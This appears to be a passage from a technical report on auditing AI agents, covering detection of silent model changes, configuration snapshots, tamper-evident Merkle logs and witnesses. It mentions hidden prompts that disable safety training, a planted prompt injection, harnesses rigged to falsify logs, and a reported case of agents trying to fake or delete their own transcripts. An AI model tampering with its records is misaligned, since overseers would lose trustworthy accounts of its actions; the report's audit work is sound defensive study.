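Occasional substitution is hard to detect because the true value of MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers. If 20% of the answers come from another model, the true value is only 4% of what it would be under complete substitution, while the random variation between samples stays about the same.

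A rerun test works better because an auditor can judge long answers one at a time. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights almost perfectly. If a provider used such a model for 20% of long answers, a random sample of 20 long answers would include at least one from that model about 99% of the time. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per answer, an honest provider would have about an 18% chance of at least one flag, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold or a second round of testing.

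Some services report the probabilities of the tokens they choose. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software, since they can reveal even a small change in the weights. But the probabilities also vary between machines running the same model, and the provider decides whether to supply them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported probabilities for up to 20 candidates for each token, while Anthropic and Mistral reported none.

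### Closed models

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and no outsider has one for a closed model. If the purchasing agent uses Claude or GPT, the firm can't rerun a request on its own machine. Karvonen and colleagues say that their methods can't verify a closed model for a customer. The developer can still use these methods on its own servers, which might have helped Anthropic find its 2025 infrastructure bugs sooner.

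If the firm buys a closed model through a reseller, it could use MMD, which needs only text, to compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. This could reveal that the reseller is serving an entirely different model. It would not reveal changes the developer makes to its own service, because those would also affect the answers used as the reference. The rank test won't work in this case because it needs the probabilities of every token.

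A developer could also give an independent auditor access to the weights and let the auditor rerun a random selection of customers' requests. Customers would have to trust the auditor and agree to share their prompts. The remaining options are to compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the original model was the one claimed, or to require a cryptographic proof.

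### Agents with hidden prompts

An agent's system prompt changes what it writes, often more than a small change to the model does. Zhu and colleagues added hidden prompts designed to disable a model's safety training. The rank test detected these with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90, higher than for any of the 4-bit models. The test can therefore help an auditor find out whether anything has changed, but it can't establish that the model has changed, because a new prompt can produce the same result.

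Suppose the shop knows that the purchasing agent should be running Llama 3.1 8B and compares the agent's messages with those of an ordinary copy. The messages will differ even if the firm and the provider are honest, because the shop's copy lacks the firm's system prompt and tool list and the agent's memory. The shop could add the published part of the prompt, but anything the firm kept private would still affect the agent's messages.

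The firm might also wrongly suspect a different model if the provider inserted a block of text before every message, as Parikh's token counts suggested for Grok, because the firm's rerun would then diverge. To tell these causes apart, the firm would have to change one element at a time, for example by repeating the rerun with an older conversation format.

An auditor could avoid much of this confusion by testing individual model calls instead of the agent's final messages. For a random sample of calls, the firm would open its commitment to the finished prompt, including notes from memory and search results. It would also supply the seed and the model's reply. The auditor would then rerun each call on a trusted copy of the model. This works only if the firm saved the complete text at the time of the call, since the memory and search results will have changed by the audit.

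It also matters which calls the auditor checks. If the final order consists of a product number, a quantity of 12 and a price of $40 each, most competent models would write exactly the same thing. A longer passage comparing suppliers gives the auditor much more evidence because the model has many more words to choose.

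## Has the agent changed between two dates?

Suppose the studio's auditor examined the purchasing agent in January, found nothing wrong, and comes back in June to check whether it has changed. The auditor can use the January agent as the reference, so this check doesn't require a trusted copy of the model.

Comparing records of the agent's parts can show exactly which part changed, but only if somebody recorded that part on both dates. Comparing the agent's behaviour can also reveal changes to parts that nobody recorded, though it rarely shows which part changed.

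### Taking a snapshot

A snapshot is a manifest of the agent's state at one moment, written so that an auditor can compare it with a later snapshot. Every snapshot needs the same list of parts. If the January snapshot has seven parts and the June one has six, the auditor can't tell whether the firm removed a part from the agent or just left it out of the record.

It also needs a single way of writing each part down. The following two lines describe the same spending rule in JSON, a common format for structured data:

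```
{"limit": 500.0, "currency": "USD"}
{"currency":"USD","limit":500}
```

Most programs would treat the two lines as equivalent, but their digests differ. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a canonical form for JSON so that hashing the same data always gives the same result. According to pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization*, the rules sort the property names and fix the format of numbers and text, which turns the first line above into the second. They don't change the order of lists. This suits an agent, because the order of the tool descriptions may affect which tool the model picks. The firm should therefore list the tools in the order the model receives them.

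The firm then computes a digest for each part and combines the digests into a root. Finally, the snapshot needs a date that the firm can't invent. Otherwise, the firm could write the snapshot in June and date it January. *RFC 3161 Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes a service that proves that data existed before a particular time. According to OmniOS's *openssl-ts, ts*, the client sends the service a hash of the file, not the file itself. The service adds the current date and time, signs the result and returns it.

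A time stamp doesn't show that the agent was running the recorded configuration. The firm could also get several different snapshots stamped on the same day and later show whichever suited it, unless it had to enter each one in a public log.

Two matching snapshots also don't prove that the agent stayed the same between them. If the firm switched to another model in March and back in May, the January and June snapshots would match. It is safer to take a snapshot at every change, and at regular intervals in case somebody makes a change without recording it.

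Some software compares digests every time an agent starts. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026) describes how its NemoClaw software checks the digest of an agent's "blueprint", which contains the agent's policies and model settings. If the digest is wrong, NemoClaw stops the launch. This prevents a firm from accidentally launching an altered blueprint, but it doesn't cover later changes to the agent's memory or to a model on someone else's server.

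### The purchasing agent in January and June

Between the two dates, the firm edits the system prompt and adds a price alert tool, and the agent's memory grows from 300 notes to 420. The toy hash function from the manifest example gives these digests:

| Part | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 81 | 81 |
| Serving software | 10 | 10 |
| System prompt | 63 | 73 |
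| Tool list | 7 | 17 |
| Guardrail | 16 | 16 |
| Memory | 40 | 5 |
| Configuration (first six parts) | 48 | 75 |
| Root (all seven parts) | 51 | 85 |

The roots differ, so something has changed. The configuration digests differ too, so the change isn't limited to memory. The individual digests that differ are those for the system prompt, the tool list and the memory.

The firm can make the comparison more precise by giving each tool its own digest. The auditor would then see that the three old tools have the same descriptions as before and that the fourth is new. The firm can also build a separate tree for memory, with one leaf per note. If one note out of 10,000 has changed, the auditor can find it in about 14 steps by starting at the top of that tree and following the digests that differ.

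### Names that stay the same

The firm doesn't have the provider's weights, so the model snapshot's digest, 24, is a digest of only the model's name, and the provider can make that name point to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open models. Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026, and on 29 January it redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

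Each old name looked like it referred to one fixed version. A customer who read the changelog would have known about the switch, but one who only compared manifests would have found the same name on both dates. The firm should therefore also record any model name the provider returns with its answers, and keep a copy of the changelog with each snapshot.

Remote tools have the same weakness. The product search tool belongs to another company, which could start listing sponsored products first without changing the tool's name, address or description. The agent might then buy different paper, although the tool list's digest would stay the same. To detect this, the firm can send the tool the same few searches every day and save the results. Somebody would have to interpret them, because prices and stock also change for ordinary reasons. The firm should also hash the tool's description each time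 the agent loads it, since the model reads that text and new wording could change what the agent does.

### Private memory

Memory changes with every order, so the auditor learns almost nothing from a new digest of the whole memory. The notes may also contain customers' details and negotiated prices that the firm doesn't want to disclose.

The firm can hash each note together with its own random string and give the auditor only the digests. Suppose 299 of January's 300 notes have unchanged digests, one has a new digest, and 120 notes have been added. The auditor can ask the firm to open the altered note and a random sample of the new ones. If an attacker planted an instruction in one of the 120 new notes, opening 20 of them would give the auditor only a one-in-six chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, the auditor would have to read all 120, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

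The digests cover only the notes the firm chose to include. To check whether the agent also reads notes from elsewhere, the auditor can open the firm's commitments to some of the finished prompts, which contain the notes the model received.

### Whether a change matters

An edit to the system prompt might raise the spending limit from $500 to $5,000, or it might correct a spelling mistake. Either edit produces a new digest, and the digest doesn't show whether the change is important. An auditor who can see both versions of the prompt can read the difference, but it is hard to predict from the text alone how a model will respond to new wording, so the auditor also needs to compare the agent's behavior before and after the edit.

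### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of a model's behaviour over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 offered through OpenAI's API. At the time, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. The press focused on one result from the first version of the study, a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 97.6% to 2.4%. Fortune (2023) reported these figures but wrongly said that the researchers had asked about one number repeatedly, when they had used 500 different primes.

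Normal Tech objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test of only primes can't distinguish ability from habit, because a model that always answers "yes" gets every question right. When Normal Tech tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither version had worked out the answer. Normal Tech concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost an ability.

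Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, about what guessing would achieve. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March version did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but the June version usually answered only yes or no, averaging 4 characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Much of the drop therefore came from the June version not following the instruction.

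An accuracy of 84.0% is hard to reconcile with Normal Tech's finding that the March version almost always guessed "prime". The difference may come from how the composite numbers were chosen. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Normal Tech excluded any number with a factor below 30.

The study's programming test also measured coding ability and answer formatting together. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The code had improved, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have broken.

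OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study isn't evidence of a silent change. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of opinion survey questions. When the researchers ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Every later method needs this check, because a difference between two dates is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs on the same date.

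### Comparing thousands of texts

Benchmarks measure whether an agent's answers are right, but a change can also show up in simpler features of the answers, such as length. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the texts.

The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose four messages from January have 40, 45, 50 and 55 words, and four from June have 50, 55, 60 and 65. Half of the January messages have 45 words or fewer, but none of the June messages do, so the gap at 45 words is 0.5. No other length gives a larger gap, so the statistic is 0.5. A gap of this size could easily be chance with only four messages on each side. Dima and colleagues compared 22,000 texts on each side and concluded from a gap of 0.015 that the texts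 came from different sources.

They then tested mixtures of texts from two models. With 11,000 texts in each set, word count alone distinguished 97% of pairs whose mixtures differed by three percentage points, but none that differed by two. Word count performed about as well as more elaborate features such as emotional tone, and often better.

Dima and colleagues also compared several features at once. They divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests to keep the extra tests from causing more false alarms.

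The method also detected a change to a system prompt. The researchers had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its original prompt and another 3,000 after adding a line that told it to ignore the statement "You are the brightest and happiest LLM ever." The average sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The test showed that something had changed, but an auditor would probably have been wrong about what the new line said if they had only the less positive reviews to go on.

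Most of the models in the study are old, and four of the six had been retired by January 2024. The test is also slow to repeat because it needs large samples. The firm could save money by using the agent's everyday messages, but those might change in length just because the studio had started ordering different supplies. Fixed test prompts avoid that problem.

### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which checks a model service every few hours. It sends each prompt in a fixed set several times, 800 requests in total, and collects answers of a few tokens. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that the distance between answers can be measured. Together, these lists form the service's fingerprint.

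To compare two fingerprints, X and Y, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

```
energy distance = 2 × average distance between X and Y
                − average distance within X
                − average distance within Y
```

If each answer were a single number, and the agent gave 1 and 3 in January and 4 and 6 in June, the average distance between the two sets would be 3 and the distance within each set would be 2. The energy distance would be 2 × 3 − 2 − 2 = 2. The system then shuffles the answers, as in the MMD test, to judge whether the distance could be due to chance.

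If such a test ran every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag an unchanged service about 438 times a year. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence over time, using numbers called e-values that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. One common method is to multiply them, so values of 2, 1.5, 3 and 2.5 give 22.5. If each new value averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier values, the product for an unchanged service has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When the evidence passes its threshold, Stability Monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

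Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they ran themselves. The first fingerprint taken after a change was enough to detect a different model family, a newer version of the model, different serving software or 8-bit weights. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests.

They also monitored several companies that served the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025. The service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. DeepInfra's service triggered an alarm at almost every fingerprint. A service that spreads requests over different machines can vary constantly, so these alarms don't show that DeepInfra kept replacing the model. In December, an alarm for another company, Parasail, had a confirmed cause. A machine had failed, and Parasail had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

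### Log-probability tracking

Some services report the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use them to detect changes, with just the letter "x" as the prompt and a one-token answer.

The reported values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method collects several samples and averages the values for each token. It then takes the average absolute difference between the two dates:

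| Token | January average | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| Second | −1.20 | −1.11 | 0.09 |

Here the average difference is 0.06. Shuffling the samples between the dates shows whether that is larger than the usual variation.

One token is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any prompt. The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and compared ten samples from each version with ten from the original. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Its AUC over all the alterations was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for MMD. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

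At GPT-4.1 prices, collecting one sample an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for MMD. At one sample an hour, collecting the ten samples for one side of a test takes ten hours.

The researchers monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above the average for that service and exceeded a fixed minimum. They had no independent record of changes to compare with, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the method missed. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius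 said it makes changes regularly.

The method can't identify the cause of a change, and it would miss a provider that only shortened its answers, because the first token could stay the same. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and prepare a consistent response to it. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter returned.

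### Border inputs

Chauvin and several of the same colleagues developed B3IT for services that return only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Rounding determines which of them the model returns, so the answer varies between requests even at a temperature of zero. A small change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become increasingly sensitive to small changes, while prompts with one clearly most likely token become useless for detecting them.

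B3IT finds border inputs by trial and error:

1. It sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers.
2. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, it samples each prompt three times and compares the answers with the record.

Suppose the model answers one prompt with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. If it later answers "The" every time, the tie has probably been broken. A strict rule would report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. For k tied tokens, n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate is limited by:

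```
false-alarm rate ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂
```

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, this limit is 25%, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Ten new samples would reduce it to 0.2%. B3IT uses three new samples per prompt but averages the differences over five prompts. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that all five ties look broken at once is about one in a thousand.

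In tests on nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. A version of MMD at temperature zero cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched. On two others, the search failed because the service hid the model's reasoning, including its first token. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so B3IT may need a new search after a change.

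The researchers also checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one, Together AI redirected the Mistral model, as the changelog confirms. They counted only changes that followed at least four stable days and lasted at least four more. This rule removes many false alarms, but it would hide a fault that the provider fixed over a weekend.

| Method | What it needs | Size of one check | Smallest change detected in tests |
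|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Full texts | Thousands of texts | About 3% of texts from another model |
| Stability Monitor | Short answers | 800 requests | Temperature 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 10 requests | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | One token | 15 requests | One step of fine-tuning |

The last column lists different kinds of change, so it doesn't rank the methods. All four are more useful to the firm than to the shop, which can't send prompts directly to the firm's provider.

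### Combining records and behaviour

If the digests match but the behaviour has changed, the firm should first repeat the test to rule out a false alarm. If the difference persists, the cause is probably something the manifest doesn't cover. For example, Parasail's customers could have had identical manifests before and after the move, because the purchasing agent's seven parts don't include the make of the hardware. Redirecting the Mistral name would also have left the manifest unchanged. Once the firm finds the cause, it can add the missing item to future snapshots.

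If the digests differ but the behaviour seems the same, the edit may be harmless, or the test may have missed its effect. Suppose the edited system prompt raises the spending limit to $5,000. Test orders that are all under $500 would give the same results as before. Because the system prompt's digest has changed, the auditor knows to read the prompt and add a test order for $600. A general test, such as sending the letter "x" straight to the provider, wouldn't reveal this edit because the request doesn't include the firm's system prompt.

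Often both will have changed, as in the June example. To find out which change matters, the auditor can restore one part at a time in a test copy of the agent. Restoring January's memory first is sensible, because memory changes most and could otherwise hide the effects of the new prompt and tool. Three changed parts give only eight combinations of old and new, so the auditor can test them all if the parts might affect one another.

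This works only for parts the firm still has. It can keep its old prompts and memory, but not a provider's secret weights. Normal Tech noted in 2023 that OpenAI maintained old versions of its models for only a few months. The firm should therefore run the behavioural tests in January and store the answers with the snapshot, because the old model may no longer be available by June.

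## What can an agent's log prove?

Snapshots from January and June show what the purchasing agent consisted of on those dates, but not what it did in between. To learn what it did, the studio's auditor needs the agent's log, which the firm's software writes as the agent works. The firm could later edit an ordinary log file without leaving a trace, so the auditor needs a log in which changes can be detected.

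### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. Suppose the agent placed eight orders in a week. The toy hash function from the manifest example turns each amount into a digest, then combines the digest with the previous chain value, starting from 0:

| Order | Amount | Digest | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 37 | 90 |
| 2 | $65 | 69 | 35 |
| 3 | $480 | 48 | 56 |
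| 4 | $60 | 19 | 71 |
| 5 | $300 | 91 | 88 |
| 6 | $75 | 72 | 44 |
| 7 | $210 | 64 | 66 |
| 8 | $150 | 46 | 42 |

For the third order, the sum is 3 × 35 + 5 × 48 + 2 = 347, which leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 97.

Suppose the firm wants to hide the $480 order. If it only deletes the third row, the fourth no longer fits, because combining 35 with 19 gives 8 instead of 71. But the firm can recalculate the later values as 8, 93, 59, 14 and 80, which makes the shortened chain consistent. The auditor can then detect the deletion only by comparing the last value, 80, with the 42 that somebody outside the firm saved earlier.

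Deleting the last order is even easier, since no later entry depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected them at every position except the final event.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To check a chain, the auditor has to work through every entry. A Merkle tree allows much shorter proofs, which is why Certificate Transparency uses one for its public logs of website certificates. The same eight orders give this tree:

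```
                      41
               /              \
           59                    50
         /    \                /    \
      70        47          53        36
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   37   69   48   19     91   72   64   46
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The shop knows its $480 order has digest 48, and the firm gives it the digests 19, 70 and 50. The shop combines 48 with 19 to get 47, then 70 with 47 to get 59, then 59 with 50 to get 41, which matches the published root. For a log of 10,000 entries, such a proof needs only 14 digests.

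A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with all the entries of an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root after four orders, which was 59. The firm supplies 50, and the auditor combines the two numbers to get 41. If 41 is the newer log's root, the first four orders have not changed.

Now the firm deletes the $480 order and builds a new tree from the other seven. Certificate Transparency's rules put four entries on the left and three on the right. The left side hashes to 66, the right side to 3, and the new root is 21.

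| Check after the deletion | Result |
|---|---|
| Recalculated hash chain, from start to finish | Passes |
| Inclusion of each remaining order under root 21 | Passes |
| Consistency with the auditor's saved root, 59 | Fails, because 59 and 3 combine to 0 instead of 21 |
| Inclusion of the shop's $480 order | Fails, because no path leads from 48 to 21 |

Both failures depend on something that a person outside the firm kept, either an old root or a copy of the order.

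### Witnesses

The firm could also present a split view, showing the shop the full log with root 41 and the auditor only the shortened log with root 21. If the auditor had never seen an earlier root, both logs would pass every check. The shop and the auditor could discover the split view by comparing roots, but they may not know of each other.

A witness is an independent organisation that signs a root only after checking that the root is consistent with the last one it signed. It needs the proof but not the entries, so it learns nothing about the orders. A witness that had signed 59 would refuse to sign 21. The shop and the auditor accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If four of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of four share at least three members, so the firm would need three dishonest witnesses to get both histories signed. If only three of the five must sign, one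 dishonest witness would be enough.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency's designers identified the danger of split views but left the method for comparing roots to later work. His system, NovaFabric, uses witnesses.

A witness can't detect a deletion that happened before it signed anything. The firm can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last signed root, so it should get new roots signed often.

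### What each entry should contain

An auditor reading the log months later will need more than the amount. For the $480 order, the firm could record:

| Field | Content | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The configuration digest, 75 in June, and the model that answered | Whether the agent ran what the firm had published |
| Grant | Identifier and digest of the studio's mandate | Whether the studio allowed the purchase |
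| Input | Digest of the finished prompt, including the product page | What the model had read |
| Action | The order as proposed and as sent, with shop, goods and amount | Whether software changed the order |
| Result | The shop's confirmation or error message | Whether the purchase went through |
| Time | Sequence number and clock time | Which events came first |

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the Agent Flight Recorder around similar fields. It also records each guardrail's verdict, the version of the policy in force, and the exact approval request a person saw. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

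An agent's log can easily omit the details of an action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but does not require its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. If an entry contained only "placed an order", it would look the same for a $480 order and a $4,800 order.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the guardrail's check of the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They wrote the failures and the queries themselves, so an investigator of a real incident might see a smaller benefit.

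### Three recorders for agents

The **Agent Flight Recorder** links events in a hash chain, gathers every 100 into a Merkle tree, and publishes a root for each batch on a blockchain. Each published root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In simulated workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, which required the software to sign a blockchain transaction. On 38 events from real programming agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

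*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle log of agents' actions on a user's own computer. An agent submits each action to a small trusted program that checks permissions and writes the entry. This took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long and took 19 milliseconds to produce. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the software reloads the stored digests for every new entry.

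PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner, who can stop the program and rebuild the tree. It also records, without checking, what the agent reports about commands the agent ran elsewhere. PunkGo does not log actions it refuses, so an auditor would not learn from the log that the purchasing agent had tried to spend $800.

**NovaFabric** packages a whole run into one signed, timestamped file and adds it to a Merkle log. In an experiment with 314 machines, its upload service lost nothing but never handled more than 61.6 requests a second. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call made through the common tool protocol MCP. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario called for, because it does not yet record some kinds of event.

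NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local storage is full, so that logging never delays the agent. For purchases, the firm may prefer instead to block each order until the log has accepted its entry. PunkGo's speed suggests that the wait would hardly matter for a few orders a day.

### Timestamps, witnesses and blockchains

The firm can publish its roots in several places, and each requires the shop to trust something different.

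| Outside record | What the shop must trust | What the parties must agree on | Does it expose two histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | The service | No, it would stamp both roots |
| Independent witnesses | That too few are dishonest to approve both histories | The witnesses and how many must sign | Yes |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Which account belongs to the firm | Yes, if everyone checks the same account |

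In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, only the version with a blockchain exposed a second history, although they did not test timestamps or witnesses. They argue that a blockchain's main advantage is that the parties don't have to choose a trusted intermediary beforehand. But the shop needs some way to learn which account is the firm's, and a firm with two accounts could publish a different history in each.

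Publishing roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower price, each root would cost about a quarter of a cent, so the firm could publish one after every order.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between parties with no common intermediary. The studio and the firm have a contract, so they can name a timestamping service or witnesses in it. A shop that has never dealt with either of them would benefit more from a blockchain.

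Each of these records, like a time stamp on a snapshot, shows only that an event happened no later than a certain time. Brömme (2026) adds in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that when several agents publish at once, the order of their records may depend on fees and network delays, so entries still need sequence numbers.

### Why a clean log cannot establish compliance

Suppose the firm claims that every order its agent placed in June fell within a grant from the studio. Zhao wants the parties to settle the wording of the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that count, who writes them and the rule for deciding, all before anybody looks at the evidence. He then argues that the agent's own log can never be enough to support such a claim:

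1. The firm writes the log and can leave out an order.
2. A sound rule must reach the same verdict whenever it sees the same records.
3. Imagine two versions of June. In one, the agent placed eight orders, all within a grant. In the other, it also placed a ninth without a grant, and the firm left it out. The log is the same in both.
4. The claim is true in the first version and false in the second, so a rule that sees only the log has to answer "undecidable".
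5. Signatures, hash chains and witnessed roots cover only the entries that the firm submitted. They verify in both versions, so adding them doesn't change the answer.
6. If the records instead contain an authentic order without a grant, that order exists in every version of June that fits them. The claim is false, whatever else is missing.

Steps 1 to 5 separate integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (no entry is missing). A Merkle log protects the integrity of the entries the firm submitted.

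Step 6 holds only if the auditor knows that the grant is absent. If the studio's list of grants for that week is lost, it may have included the right one. Zhao also assumes that the firm never logs an action that did not happen. Without this assumption, the auditor would need the shop's or the payment service's record to confirm the order. A firm would seldom invent evidence against itself, but an intruder with access to the log might.

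Applied to the June claim, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The firm's log shows eight orders with grants, and all its digests verify | Undecidable |
| The log and the shop's records show an order that the studio's complete list of grants doesn't cover | Contradicted |
| The same order, but the list of grants for that week is lost | Undecidable |
| A payment service that every order must pass through shows the same eight orders, and the studio's list has a grant for each | Supported |

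In Zhao's hypothetical example, a document agent's signed log lists three emails and verifies correctly, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The verdict on the fourth email is still "undecidable", because a person might have sent it from the same account. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

### The 28 falsified records

Zhao cites an experiment that shows the difference between integrity and completeness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually also write the log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and then made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated it over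 the false entries.

The researchers also kept a separate ledger outside the harness. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They found all 28 by comparing this ledger with the harness's log, counting anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the log as an invention.

That was the easiest of their tests, because they knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and checked one record at a time. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, where they wrote some of the rules after seeing the records, it found 109 of 115 alterations.

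Reading a log carefully does not reliably reveal whether it has been altered. Of three language models, the one best at telling altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for a similar one. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

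Dai and colleagues' ledger records whether the last program succeeded or failed, but not the text it returned, because that text never goes back to the model. The operator also controls the ledger and could rewrite it. To check for such changes, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

### Choosing a second writer

Several companies already hold records that the firm doesn't write. The provider stores model calls, the shop stores orders, and the payment service stores payments. If the firm's log lists eight orders and the payment service lists nine payments, the auditor can investigate the extra payment. The provider's records would show the model's answers, but not whether the provider served the model it advertised.

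The auditor can rely on the comparison only if the agent has no other way to buy things. An order paid for from a second account would appear in neither the log nor the payment service's list. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping payment credentials away from the agent and sending every order through one gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, so outsiders can confirm that the gateway's recording code is the published version.

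The gateway also has to be out of the agent's reach. According to Brömme, independent investigators documented OpenAI's agents trying to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Disclosing some entries and not others

The log contains prices, suppliers and customers' details that the firm won't want to publish. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore splits each event in two. The log holds a short record with a digest of the content, and the content itself sits elsewhere in encrypted form. One master key generates a key for each batch, and each batch key generates a key for every event in that batch:

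```
batch key  =  derive(master key, batch number)
event key  =  derive(batch key, event number)
```

If the auditor asks about three orders, the firm hands over the keys for those events. The auditor decrypts the events, checks their digests against the log, and can't read the others. But anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch. The firm must also keep the encrypted content safe, because a digest can't restore a lost entry.

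The short records stay readable and include the time and the name of the tool. A competitor who saw them could learn, without decrypting anything, how often the studio buys supplies.

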